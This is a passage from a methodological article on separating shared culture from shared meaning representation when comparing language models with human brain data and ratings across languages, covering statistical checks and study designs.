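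For simple stories, well over half of the match between models and brains seems to be common to speakers of these three languages. The rest includes the effects of skill in the language, tokenization and differences between people, so the effect of shared culture must be smaller than this remainder. It is probably much smaller than the effect of shared culture on survey answers about values. But nobody has yet scanned people while they listened to material on which their cultures disagree.

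Studies of bilingual people remove the differences between individuals and scanners, because the same person takes part in both languages. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) summarizes work by Chen and colleagues in which people who knew English and Chinese read stories in both. Their brains represented meaning in largely the same way, but the language systematically altered the finer details. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* describes recordings from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in which the relations among concepts also stayed similar across a person's two languages and resembled those inside mBERT. Still, bilinguals have spent years connecting their two languages, so their brains may represent English and Chinese more similarly than the brains of two people who each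 know only one.

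## How can the confound be detected in an existing study?

Most published comparisons pair a model with one group of English speakers. A reader can't add participants from other language backgrounds afterwards, but can often combine the study's data, if available, with published ratings from other languages. The table lists five checks, starting with those that need the least extra data. As before, U is the universal part of a set of ratings and C is the part specific to a language or culture.

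| Check | Data needed | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| List the languages of participants, items, prompts and training text | The paper and the model's documentation | If they are all English, the score can't separate U from C |
| Split the items by how stable their meaning is across languages | A published measure of stability | If the match stays high on unstable items, the model has probably learned English C |
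| Compare the score with human agreement across languages | Ratings of the same items by speakers of another language | If the score is above the square root of that agreement, some of it comes from C |
| Compare the model with both groups of speakers | The same ratings and their reliability | If the model fits English speakers better, there is a shared-culture effect or one of its rivals |
| Plot scores against cultural or linguistic distance | The same items in many populations | If scores fall with distance, background matters, but the cause is still open |

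### Recording the languages

The list should include every language the participants know, where they live, and whether the items are translations. For the model, it should cover the prompt language and the text used in pretraining and tuning. If a second model scored the answers, the list should include its languages too.

Some of the information needed to detect the confound will usually be missing, because few developers disclose the mix of languages in their training data and some studies don't report the participants' languages. When the training mix is unknown, English is the safest guess for the dominant language, even for a Chinese or Japanese model.

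A study of many languages can still have the confound if all the participants also know English, as in the brain-imaging study of 21 languages. If everything in a study is in English, or every participant knows English, the score could be inflated, but this alone doesn't show that it is.

### Stable and unstable meanings

One check that requires no new participants is to split the items into words with stable meanings, such as numbers, and words with unstable ones, such as emotions. Suppose that English speakers' ratings are 0.7 U, 0.1 C and 0.2 noise for the stable words, and 0.3 U, 0.5 C and 0.2 noise for the unstable ones. A model with no C (0.8 U and 0.2 noise) would correlate with them at 0.75 on the stable words and 0.49 on the unstable ones. A model with the same mix as the English speakers would correlate with them at 0.80 on both. A correlation that is as high on unstable words as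 on stable ones is therefore a warning sign, although most researchers would welcome it.

The split could use Thompson and colleagues' ranking of 21 domains. Splitting by domain is better than splitting by word, because the scores behind the ranking are a poor guide to individual words. The English ratings also have to be equally reliable in both halves. A drop in the model's score on unstable words is harder to interpret, because the model may lack English C or may just be bad at emotion words.

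### A second ceiling

The usual noise ceiling counts English C as signal. Researchers can use ratings by speakers of another language to estimate how well a model could do without any English C.

In the worked example, where people's ratings are 0.5 U, 0.3 C and 0.2 noise, English and Chinese speakers correlate at 0.50. A model without English C can score higher than that, up to √0.50, or 0.71, if it is pure U. The correlation between the two groups is lower because Chinese speakers' ratings also contain Chinese C and noise, which don't help predict English speakers' ratings. Models A and B, at 0.80 and 0.74, exceed the 0.71 limit, so they must contain some English C. A score below 0.71 doesn't show whether a model contains English C, since even a model with no U can score 0.49.

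The limit depends on which language the second group speaks. In *Multi-SimLex*, English word-similarity ratings correlated at 0.78 with Mandarin ratings and 0.66 with Kiswahili ratings, which gives limits of 0.88 and 0.81. A model that correlated with the English raters at 0.85 would exceed the Kiswahili limit but not the Mandarin one. Poor translations make the limit too low, and related languages make it too high because they have some C in common. The calculation also assumes that U is the same share of both groups' ratings.

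RSA studies often have a similarity table for each participant. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* estimates a noise ceiling by correlating each participant's table with the average table of the others. A researcher could also correlate each English speaker's table with the average table of an equally large group of Chinese speakers. The difference between the two correlations shows how much of the agreement among English speakers is specific to them.

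### Why a partial correlation gives the wrong answer

With ratings from both groups, researchers can test whether the model's ratings still match those of English speakers after controlling for those of Chinese speakers. A partial correlation seems suited to this, because it removes from two variables whatever a third can predict, then correlates what is left.

Take the model with 0.8 U, 0.2 noise and no C. It correlates with each group at √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.632. The partial correlation with English speakers, controlling for Chinese speakers, is

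(0.632 − 0.632 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.632²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.47

With a thousand words, this would be highly significant, and a researcher might wrongly report that the model has learned something specific to English speakers. The Chinese ratings are only half U, so controlling for them leaves much of U in both the model's ratings and the English ones, which therefore still correlate.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33.

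Larger samples make the mistake more likely, because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations with a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate was 12% with 30 observations and 76% with 30,000, although the correlations in the larger sample were weaker. Researchers who compare ratings of thousands of words therefore face this risk.

They also found that error rates were highest when reliability was moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern arises from giving the predictor and the control variable the same reliability. When only the control's reliability changes, a more reliable control always reduces the spurious correlation.

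Even an unlimited number of Chinese raters would lower the partial correlation only from 0.47 to 0.40, because averaging their ratings removes their noise but not their C. Correcting all three correlations for noise would instead raise it to 0.62. Controlling for the average of nine unrelated languages would lower it to 0.16, because each language's C would partly cancel the others'.

### Using the difference between correlations

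Subtracting one group's correlation with the model from the other's avoids the problem. The model without C correlates with both groups at 0.63, so the difference is correctly zero. Model A's difference is 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.30, and Model B's is 0.74 − 0.32, or 0.42. U contributes equally to both correlations, so subtracting removes it and leaves the shared-culture effect.

This works only if both groups' ratings are equally reliable. Suppose that the Chinese study had fewer raters and a reliability of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The model without C would then correlate with the Chinese ratings at 0.50, and the difference of 0.13 would look like a shared-culture effect. The remedy is to divide each correlation by the square root of the reliability of the human ratings:

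English: 0.632 / √0.8 = 0.71

Chinese: 0.50 / √0.5 = 0.71

The difference is zero again. If the researcher prompted the model separately in each language, its answers may also be less consistent in one of them. The researcher then has to divide each correlation by √(reliability of the human ratings × reliability of the model's answers), and can estimate the model's reliability by asking it the same questions again.

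U may still be a larger share of one group's reliable variance than of the other's, for example if all the items were originally written in English and suit English speakers best. Data from a third, unrelated language can test this. If the noise-corrected correlations are 0.6 between English and Chinese, 0.6 between English and Turkish, and 0.5 between Chinese and Turkish, the U share is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 0.72, for English and 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.50, for Chinese. A model that captured only U would then score 0.85 with English speakers and 0.71 with Chinese speakers. Only a larger difference than this would suggest shared culture.

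### Is the difference larger than chance?

The difference between the model's correlations with the two human groups needs its own test. Because both correlations use the same model ratings, this test also requires the correlation between the two human groups. Researchers often test each correlation against zero and compare the results instead, which doesn't test whether the correlations differ. With 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, as García-Pérez (2024) points out in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*

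García-Pérez simulated ten such tests and found five inadvisable because their false-positive rates were far from the intended 5%. The other five performed about equally well, though none worked well with every kind of non-normal data. The free R package *cocor* runs the tests. García-Pérez found 27 psychology papers from 2023 that used it for this kind of comparison, and ten of them didn't specify which test was used.

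These tests compare uncorrected correlations. Correcting for reliability adds uncertainty because the reliabilities are estimates. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example with a correlation of 0.6, two reliabilities of 0.5 and samples of 100. The conventional 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation runs from 0.95 to 1, but an interval that allows for uncertainty in the reliabilities runs from 0.84 to 1. When raw data are available, Moss recommends other methods, including the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on random resamples of the data.

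The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. With data that unreliable, collecting more ratings would be better than applying the correction.

RSA needs extra care because the entries in a similarity table are not independent, a problem that *Statistical inference on representational geometries* discusses. The 67 words in Ogg and Wolmetz's study form 2,211 pairs, and one oddly rated word affects all 66 pairs that contain it. A test that treats the pairs as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole words, each with all its pairs, gives a more accurate margin of error.

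### Scores across many populations

A comparison of two groups can go wrong because of one bad translation or one unusual sample. With ratings from a dozen or more populations, a researcher can check whether the score falls steadily with a population's cultural or linguistic distance from the main source of the model's training text.

A decline alone doesn't show which aspect of a population's background matters, since the survey scores in Atari and colleagues' study followed national wealth even more closely than cultural distance. Including linguistic distance, cultural distance and wealth in the same analysis helps, but they overlap so much that many populations are needed to separate them. Because of Galton's problem, ten European countries provide much less evidence than ten unrelated societies would. The evidence is stronger if a model trained mainly on another language shows the opposite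 pattern, as a Chinese-dominant model did with Guo and colleagues' brain data.

### When the questions are not equivalent

A model may fit Chinese speakers worse than English speakers for reasons unrelated to shared culture. The simplest is a poor translation. If the translation changed the question for the Chinese participants, we would not expect the model's English answers to match theirs.

Even a careful translation can change the answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares models' answers to Lithuanian and English versions of the same questionnaire. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points on the rating scale, about five times as much as between two runs in the same language, and the two versions' answers correlated at 0.889. The wording or the language itself could be responsible. Giving both versions to bilingual people would help distinguish the two, because a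 large shift within the same person suggests that the wording is responsible. However, some bilinguals may also think about a question differently in each language.

Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that questions measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Many analyses treat an answer as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and its intercept is the expected answer when the trait score is zero. Attendance at religious services, for example, may be a good sign of how religious people are in one country but a poor one in a country where most people worship at home, so the item's loading would differ between the two. Sühr and colleagues explain that strong invariance requires all these parameters to be equal across groups, while metric invariance, a weaker form, requires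 only equal loadings.

Differential item functioning occurs when people in different groups have the same level of a trait but tend to answer a particular item differently. An English speaker who is rather sad may agree with "I feel blue", but an equally sad German speaker would probably reject the literal translation, because "blau" also means drunk. This distorts alignment scores more than a general difference in how people use the scale. If Chinese participants rate every item half a point higher, their correlation with the model stays the same, but it changes if only their ratings of six mistranslated items out of fifty shift.

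Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, measured how common this is in translated tests. They gave just over 100 models a set of mathematics problems in 11 languages and a general-knowledge test in seven. For each language, they estimated the difficulty of every question from

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

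Some languages were harder overall, so the scales were aligned using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least. Even so, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. The chance of a correct answer shifted by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points where the difference was significant. Swahili had the highest share of affected general-knowledge questions, at 69%. Difficulty changed less for questions on science and medicine than for those on other subjects.

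Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions. That is sensible for a test of knowledge, but in a study of shared culture it could remove the differences the study is meant to measure. Kiswahili speakers rated "woman" and "wife" as far more similar than English speakers did, and a statistical screen would flag that pair even though the difference comes from the vocabulary of the two languages. Bilingual reviewers have to decide which flagged items are mistranslations and which are real differences in meaning. The test-takers in Dhar and colleagues' study were models, so some questions may have become harder only because the models handled certain Swahili words poorly.

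Measurement invariance can also fail between people and models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models took a personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which distorted scores by up to 1.5 points. Their answers also did not group into the five traits found in people. The paper also cites work in which models' scores varied by 5% to 20% between translations of the same item. If a model agrees with almost everything, and does so more in one language than another, its alignment score can differ between the languages even when what it has learned about people's views is the same.

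### Weak skill in the language

As with the brain data, a model that understands Chinese poorly will match Chinese speakers poorly when tested in Chinese. If language skill fully explained the poor match, models should match a population's answers better as they get better at its language.

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models with higher scores on language tests also matched that language's speakers better. They asked nine models, in four languages, to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic. Another model labelled each imagined answer as for or against, and they compared the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. When they related the test scores to this match, they adjusted for how consistent each model's answers were.

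| Model family | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | better match | better match | better match | better match |
| OLMo (Ai2) | better match | better match | no clear relation | no clear relation |
| GPT (OpenAI) | no clear relation | no clear relation | worse match | worse match |

More skilled models therefore don't reliably match people's values more closely. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that skill may help up to a point, after which the preferences of developers and raters matter more. That would fit the pattern in the table, but with nine models in three families, each relationship depends on very few models. Consistency predicted a close match more reliably than skill did, since models that gave steadier answers matched people better in all four languages.

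The second ceiling is not useful for these data. Most pairs of countries correlated at 0.7 to 0.95, and even a correlation of 0.7 gives a limit of √0.7, or about 0.84, which is well above the best model scores of around 0.7.

Rystrøm and colleagues also tested whether models were closer to American values than to those of the countries where the language they answered in is spoken. All nine models were closer to American values when they answered in Portuguese, and none were when they answered in Dutch. But in their preprint, which covered six models, none were in Portuguese and five were in Dutch. Between the two versions, they replaced the model that labelled the answers and changed how they selected the questions. A finding about whose values a model shares can evidently depend on such choices, so rescoring some of the answers by hand or with another model is worthwhile.

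Sometimes the effects of language skill and culture can't be separated. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that nearly all of 26 models, including models built for Arabic, matched survey data worse when asked in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English. Most of the models are also weaker in these languages, and the paper leaves open whether language skill or culture caused the worse match.

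### Varying language and culture separately

A better way to isolate skill is to ask about more than one culture in each language. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked everyday questions, such as the age at which children start preschool, about the United States and another country or region. They asked both versions in English and in the other place's language, with 500 questions for each combination of culture and language.

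A model with weak Chinese should do badly on questions in Chinese whether they concern China or America. A model that knows little about China should do badly on questions about China in either language. To find out whether Chinese gives access to knowledge about China in particular, a researcher can calculate

(China in Chinese − China in English) − (America in Chinese − America in English)

General weakness in Chinese lowers the first term in each bracket, so it largely cancels out.

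Across eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Scores on questions about Iran were 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models with little or no Persian training text. The gains in Chinese and Indonesian are hard to explain by language skill, since most of the models had learned mainly from English. But the scoring may account for part of the gains. The models gave short answers, and a local snack or festival can have several English names, so a correct answer in English may not match the translated answer list.

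Asking in a country's language did not remove the American advantage. When the questions were in Spanish, seven of the eight models did better on those about the United States than on those about Spain. Llama 3 8B scored 74.5 on the United States and 58.9 on Spain, while the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only one point. Poor Spanish can't explain the difference, because both sets of questions were in Spanish.

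These questions test knowledge of customs, but the same design would work for judgments. If a model's match with Chinese speakers falls equally for number words and emotion words, the more likely cause is the model's weak Chinese. If it falls mostly for emotion words, the more likely cause is differences in meaning, as long as the model understands both kinds of word about equally well.

### Tokens and random variation

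Tokenization can also lower a score. If it is the cause, the match should be worst for words that the tokenizer splits into the most pieces. A researcher can count the tokens in each item and check whether the drop remains among words that the tokenizer keeps whole. Common words tend to have fewer tokens, so the comparison should also adjust for word frequency.

Finally, translation changes every word of a prompt, and even small changes of wording can alter a model's answers, as the noise-to-signal ratios for survey answers showed. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, used a simple control for this. They asked the model Qwen3-14B more than 750 questions about the customs of 29 regions in six languages, then repeated the test with random strings of characters added to the questions. The strings lowered accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly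 from one string to another (*p* = 0.80). It did differ significantly between languages (*p* = 0.00000001), so random disturbance of the prompt was not enough to explain the effect of language. The same control would suit a study of similarity ratings, where a drop between languages should be clearly larger than the drop from adding meaningless text or rewording the instructions in English.

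## Which sampling designs separate shared culture from shared representation?

Researchers planning a new study can choose people and models for which shared culture and shared representation predict different scores, whereas checks on a published study can only use the people and models it included. The simplest way is a crossed design, which compares every model group with every human group.

The smallest version needs speakers of two languages and two models, each trained mainly on one of those languages. The brain-imaging study by Guo and colleagues contains such a set of four scores:

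| | English listeners | Chinese listeners |
|---|---|---|
| English-dominant model | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chinese-dominant model | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The matched pairs average 0.85 and the unmatched pairs about 0.55. The advantage of matching is

(0.85 + 0.85)/2 − (0.50 + 0.59)/2 = 0.305, or about 0.31

The calculation is useful because each model and each group of listeners contributes to both averages. If noisy recordings lowered every score for Chinese listeners by 0.10, both averages would fall by 0.05 and the difference would stay the same. It would also stay the same if one model were better at predicting everyone's brain activity.

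The subtraction doesn't remove effects specific to one combination of model and group. The English-dominant model's poor Chinese lowers only its score for Chinese listeners, which increases the advantage of matching. Part of the 0.31 therefore reflects skill in the language.

*Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) compares German-trained and English-trained models on personality questionnaires in both languages. The test was how well the models' ratings of similarity between items' meanings predicted the correlations between people's answers. The German-trained models did better on the German items than on the English ones. But two English-trained models did about equally well in both languages, and a third did slightly better in German. Perhaps the German answers were easier to predict. If so, a study of the German-trained models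 alone would have overestimated the advantage of matching a model's training language to the questionnaire's language.

### What the unmatched average contains

An unmatched model and group still share U, so an average of 0.55 is evidence of shared structure. The average would measure that structure alone only if the two languages' C patterns were unrelated and each model had been trained only on text in its own language.

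The advantage of matching captures only the part of culture that English and Chinese speakers don't share. They watch some of the same films, read translations of the same books and learn the same science. Suppose people and models all have 0.5 U, 0.3 C and 0.2 noise, and the two C patterns correlate at *ρ*. Matched pairs then score 0.80 and unmatched pairs score 0.5 + 0.3*ρ*. With no contact, *ρ* is 0 and the unmatched score is 0.50. If contact raises *ρ* to 0.4, the unmatched score rises to 0.62 and the advantage of matching falls from 0.30 to 0.18, even though U hasn't changed.

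The models were also trained on both languages, so pairing the Chinese-dominant model with English listeners creates only a partial mismatch. Removing translated texts from the training data would not solve this. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) describes four models trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens in several languages, with translated text making up 0% to 5% of the total. All four came to represent the languages in a partly shared space, and the amount of translated text made little or no difference.

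Contact and mixed training text raise the unmatched average, while poor skill in the listeners' language lowers it, so the true contribution of U could be above or below 0.55.

Researchers also need to know what a network with no relevant knowledge would score. Parra found that models trained on protein sequences scored 0.03 or less on brain data, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text, so the network's architecture alone probably explains little of the match. But the two studies measured brain scores differently, so researchers can't simply subtract 0.03 from 0.55. A new study should include its own control of this kind.

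### Other ways to choose people and models

Six other designs address parts of the problem that a crossed design with two languages leaves unsolved.

| Design | Holds constant | Varies | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language in several societies | Most of the language and the wording of the questions | Society | Whether another language would give different results |
| Several languages in one society | Government, national media and much of the schooling | Language | Differences in religion, class or ethnicity between the language groups |
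| Bilinguals tested in both languages | The person | Language of the task | How far each language has changed the other |
| Groups scarcely present in training text | The model and the task | How much the model has read by or about the group | Differences in schooling, literacy and experience with tests |
| Non-verbal tasks | The pictures or sounds, with no translation | Participants' language background | Effects of language on perception, and how the model receives the material |
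| Models trained from scratch on matched corpora | Architecture, training method and amount of text | Training language | Differences in topic, and whether larger models behave the same way |

Algeria and Saudi Arabia suit the first design. They were the only two of the 16 societies for which Eriksson and colleagues tested local-language prompts that shared a language, Arabic. If a model fits one better than the other, a difference in language can't be the main reason. English allows many more such comparisons. However, Blasi and colleagues cite the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's argument that there is a core "Anglo English" with its own cultural history, which speakers in other countries may partly take on with the language.

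Studies of several languages in one society have mostly compared people with other people. Blasi and colleagues describe research finding that speakers of languages without an obligatory future tense save more and smoke less than demographically similar people in the same country whose languages require one. They are rightly cautious about the cause, because families pass on norms and religion along with a language. They also describe a comparison of spoken English with British Sign Language. The two groups' brains represented broad categories such as animals similarly but differed notably for specific ones such as lions.

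A researcher could add a model to this design by testing it alongside, for example, Kazakh and Russian speakers from one city and analysing the two groups' answers separately. The colour-naming study from Kazakhstan pooled the answers of its Kazakh and Russian speakers.

### The same person in two languages

With bilingual participants, a researcher can change the language of a task without changing the person. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, asked bilingual Chinese participants and European Americans to group objects. The Chinese participants grouped them more by relationship and less by category than the Americans did, whether the test was in English or Chinese. But participants from mainland China and Taiwan relied on relationships more when tested in Chinese than in English. Culture and test language therefore both had an effect.

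Comparing bilingual participants with models would show whether culture or the language of the task contributes to an alignment score. Each participant would answer in both English and Chinese, and the researcher would compare each set of answers with an English-trained and a Chinese-trained model. If the participants' culture matters, the Chinese-trained model should fit both sets better. If the language of the task matters, the better-fitting model should be the one trained in the language of the answers.

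Little suitable data exists. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), which tested Dutch-English models, mentions that a lack of bilingual human responses is a general problem. Only one of its two sets of test materials had produced an effect in bilingual people, so the other could not show whether the models behaved like them.

Bilinguals are also an unusual population, since many have lived in two cultures. They are most useful for checking translations and for measuring the effect of the task language. They can't replace people who know only one of the languages.

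### People the model has read little about

A high score is more convincing if the participants' language and customs barely appear in the training text. To find such participants, a researcher has to measure what a model could have read about a group in any language, not just its own. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o represented a society's values more accurately when the society's language had a larger presence online. But Swahili and Hindi were outliers, possibly because English is widely used in Kenya and India.

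*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) used models to simulate six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimané of Bolivia, and the simulated answers generally agreed with published experiments. However, the models worked from cultural profiles built partly from web pages, and their training text could easily have included those experiments. The study tests whether a model can use descriptions of a society to predict its members' behaviour. A test of shared representation would use new human data and a model that hasn't been told whom to imitate.

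People with little exposure to the web also tend to have little schooling. Blasi and colleagues report that English speakers prefer pictures with the person acting on the left, while Arabic speakers prefer the reverse, in line with the direction of their writing. Speakers of Spanish and Yucatec Maya who cannot read show no preference. If a model matched American students better than it matched the Tsimané, literacy could be part of the reason. A comparison group with little schooling from a well-documented society would help test this.

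Using pictures avoids translation but doesn't remove the influence of language. Blasi and colleagues describe an experiment in which English and Greek speakers silently looked at scenes such as a player kicking a ball into a goal. Within half a second, the English speakers were looking more at the action that caused the movement, which English verbs tend to express.

In *Common Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked 32 Chinese-Japanese bilinguals whether two consecutive pictures or sentences belonged to the same event. Accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between Chinese, Japanese and pictures, which makes the task suitable for comparing the three. The task would be harder to give to a language model, because a language would enter even the picture condition. A text-only model needs a description of each picture,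 and models that accept images usually learned to interpret them from captions.

### Models that have read only one language

Training models from scratch lets researchers control the text each model is trained on. They can use the same architecture, training procedure and amount of text for every language, but files of equal size hold different amounts of content in different languages. *Goldfish* (2024), a collection of 1,154 small models for 350 languages, adjusts file sizes to correct for this. Khmer text takes up 3.91 times as many bytes as English text with the same content, so the Khmer models were trained on proportionally larger files.

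Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used these models to test whether shared structure can arise without a model reading both languages. They chose nine languages, which form 36 pairs, and found that English made up at most 0.1% of the text in the non-English corpora. They gave each model the same sentences in its own language and compared the models' internal states using the measure from the colour study, in which a perfect match scores 1. The average score was 0.78 for matched translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentence pairs.

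They also rotated one model's internal states to line up with another's, which leaves the distances among the rotated states unchanged. After the rotation, the nearest state in the other model belonged to the correct translation for 89% of new sentences.

In another test, the German model read "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"). At the word for France, the researchers replaced the model's internal state with a rotated state from the English model, recorded while that model read the name of a different country. The German model then gave the other country's capital a higher probability in 85% of cases. This happened in 98% of cases when the replacement came from the German model itself, and in about 50% when the replacement was random numbers.

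This is strong evidence that models can develop common structure without being trained on each other's languages. But Zhou and colleagues compared models only with other models, so the experiment doesn't show that people share that structure. German and English text also describe many of the same countries, companies and films. The similarity measure can depend heavily on a few strong patterns in the data, so models with a score of 0.78 could still differ in finer meaning. The three separately trained BERT models that Zada and colleagues examined had much less in common after rotation.

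Issam and colleagues tested bilingual models against data from second-language readers. They trained 55 models on up to a billion tokens per language, with a separate tokenizer for each language pair. A Turkish-English tokenizer splits English words differently from a German-English one, which could itself affect how well a model fits the reading data. As a control, they trained English-only models with the same tokenizers. Except on first fixations, the bilingual models' advantage from matching the reader's language pair was generally larger than any advantage in the control.

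Matching the topics of the training text is more difficult, because one corpus may contain more news and another more religious writing. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) provides text in several languages that approximates what children might encounter, which could be a useful alternative to web pages. But the more closely a researcher matches topics, the less the corpora can reflect real differences in what communities write about. A study should therefore use both ordinary and topic-matched text. If the advantage of matching languages disappears with topic-matched text, it came mostly from what people write about rather than the language itself.

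### Galton's problem

When a study adds more languages, related ones provide overlapping evidence. In 1889, Francis Galton raised this objection to comparisons between societies. Spanish and Portuguese, for instance, inherited many of the same features from Latin. Languages can also become similar through contact, as when Korean and Vietnamese borrowed words from Chinese.

Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, gives the example of a worldwide correlation between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds. Languages with few speakers and few sounds are concentrated in the Americas, Australia and Oceania. Within each region, the correlation is weak and sometimes reversed. Jäger also reproduces deliberately silly correlations from earlier work, such as one between tonal languages and places where acacia trees grow.

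An alignment study could make the same mistake. If an English-trained model fits speakers of six European languages better than speakers of four East Asian ones, the ten scores may amount to little more than one comparison between two regions. The formula for correlated forecasts, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), roughly estimates how many independent languages the sample is equivalent to. Ten closely related languages whose results correlate at 0.8 would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent languages, while ten whose results correlate at only 0.1 would be equivalent to about 5.3.

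One remedy is to sample languages from different families and regions. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes a sample of 50 languages by the linguist Revere Perkins, who included no more than one from each major family or cultural area, but three of the African languages may still be distantly related. The linguist Matthew Dryer divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern only if it appeared in all five. These methods discard most of the available languages and still can't guarantee that the rest are independent.

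The alternative is to keep related languages and include their relationships in the analysis:

score = intercept + slope × language distance + ancestry term + contact term + noise

The ancestry term allows each language to depart from the general trend, and assumes that languages with a longer common history depart in more similar ways. If a model fits both Spanish and Portuguese speakers unusually well, the analysis therefore treats this as little more than one piece of evidence. The contact term does the same for languages that are neighbours or have a long history of exchange. Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend methods of this kind, which biologists developed to compare related species, because they let researchers keep all their data.

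Ten languages, however, are too few to estimate the strength of all these relationships well. A small study should start with languages from different families, include a measure of contact, and repeat the analysis with weaker and stronger assumptions about ancestry.

### How many languages are enough?

Guo and colleagues recommend at least ten languages for estimating how alignment scores change with language distance. They calculate that about ten would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. Although *k* languages give *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise distances, these are not all independent. The intercept and two other predictors (the share of training text and the number of tokens per word) use three degrees of freedom, which leaves about *k* − 3, so a study with three languages has none left for testing a trend.

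Ten languages is better treated as a minimum, because the number needed depends on how strongly scores correlate with distance. By a standard approximation, a simple test with ten independent languages has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.78. Having the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 would require about 47 languages.

Testing more people in each language can't make up for having few languages. Suppose that languages vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that people within each language vary with a standard deviation of 0.20. For *k* languages and *n* people in each, the standard error of the overall average is

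√((0.10² + 0.20²/*n*) / *k*)

| Languages | People per language | Total people | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.034 |

Adding participants reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from differences between people. With three languages, even millions of participants could not bring the standard error below 0.058, but spreading the original 90 people over ten languages lowers it to 0.038.

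An analysis that treats each participant as separate evidence about language distance will make the result look more certain than it is. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the standard analysis gave a *p*-value below 0.005 for the distance effect. When they resampled whole languages instead of individuals, the *p*-value rose to 0.031, and even that figure is unreliable with only three languages.

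Pairs of languages are not independent data points when they have a language in common. Zhou and colleagues found that the more two languages differed in grammar, the less similar their models' internal states were, with a correlation of −0.64 across 36 pairs. But each of the nine languages appears in eight of those pairs, so one unusual model could affect nearly a quarter of the data.

Guo and colleagues recommend choosing languages with different writing systems, because the writing system affects how many tokens a word requires. They also note that recordings of Cantonese speakers listening to *The Little Prince* are available, but the listeners' average age was 69. Combining these recordings with those of university students would add a difference in age as well as language.

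### Fewer unexposed people, and less unexposed text

The spread of English makes it harder to find people with no exposure to the culture in a model's training text. According to Blasi and colleagues, almost 1.2 billion internet users spoke English in 2020, compared with 0.9 billion for Chinese and 0.2 billion for Arabic. Online panels reach only internet users, many of whom will know some English. Some participants who speak no English will still have grown up with American films and translated software.

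Text written by AI creates a similar problem on the model's side. If Korean websites publish text from models trained mostly on English, a new model trained only on Korean can learn some English C from it. AI may also change how people speak and write. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports an influence on speech, and *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) describes a loss of variety in the age of language models. As the C patterns become more alike, unmatched scores will rise even if models represent no more of U than before.

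Researchers can train models on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and compare them with human ratings collected in the same period. This reduces the influence of AI-written text, but not the older influence of English. Researchers should also ask participants about the languages they know, the media they follow and their use of chatbots, then test whether the answers predict how closely the models match the human ratings.

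Researchers can't train a matched model for some of the least exposed groups. Blasi and colleagues report that roughly 40% of languages lack a developed writing system, and many written languages have too little text for training. Researchers can still collect judgments from speakers of these languages and compare them with the output of models trained on other languages. The judgments will remain useful for testing later models as long as researchers keep them out of the training text.

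### A complete study plan

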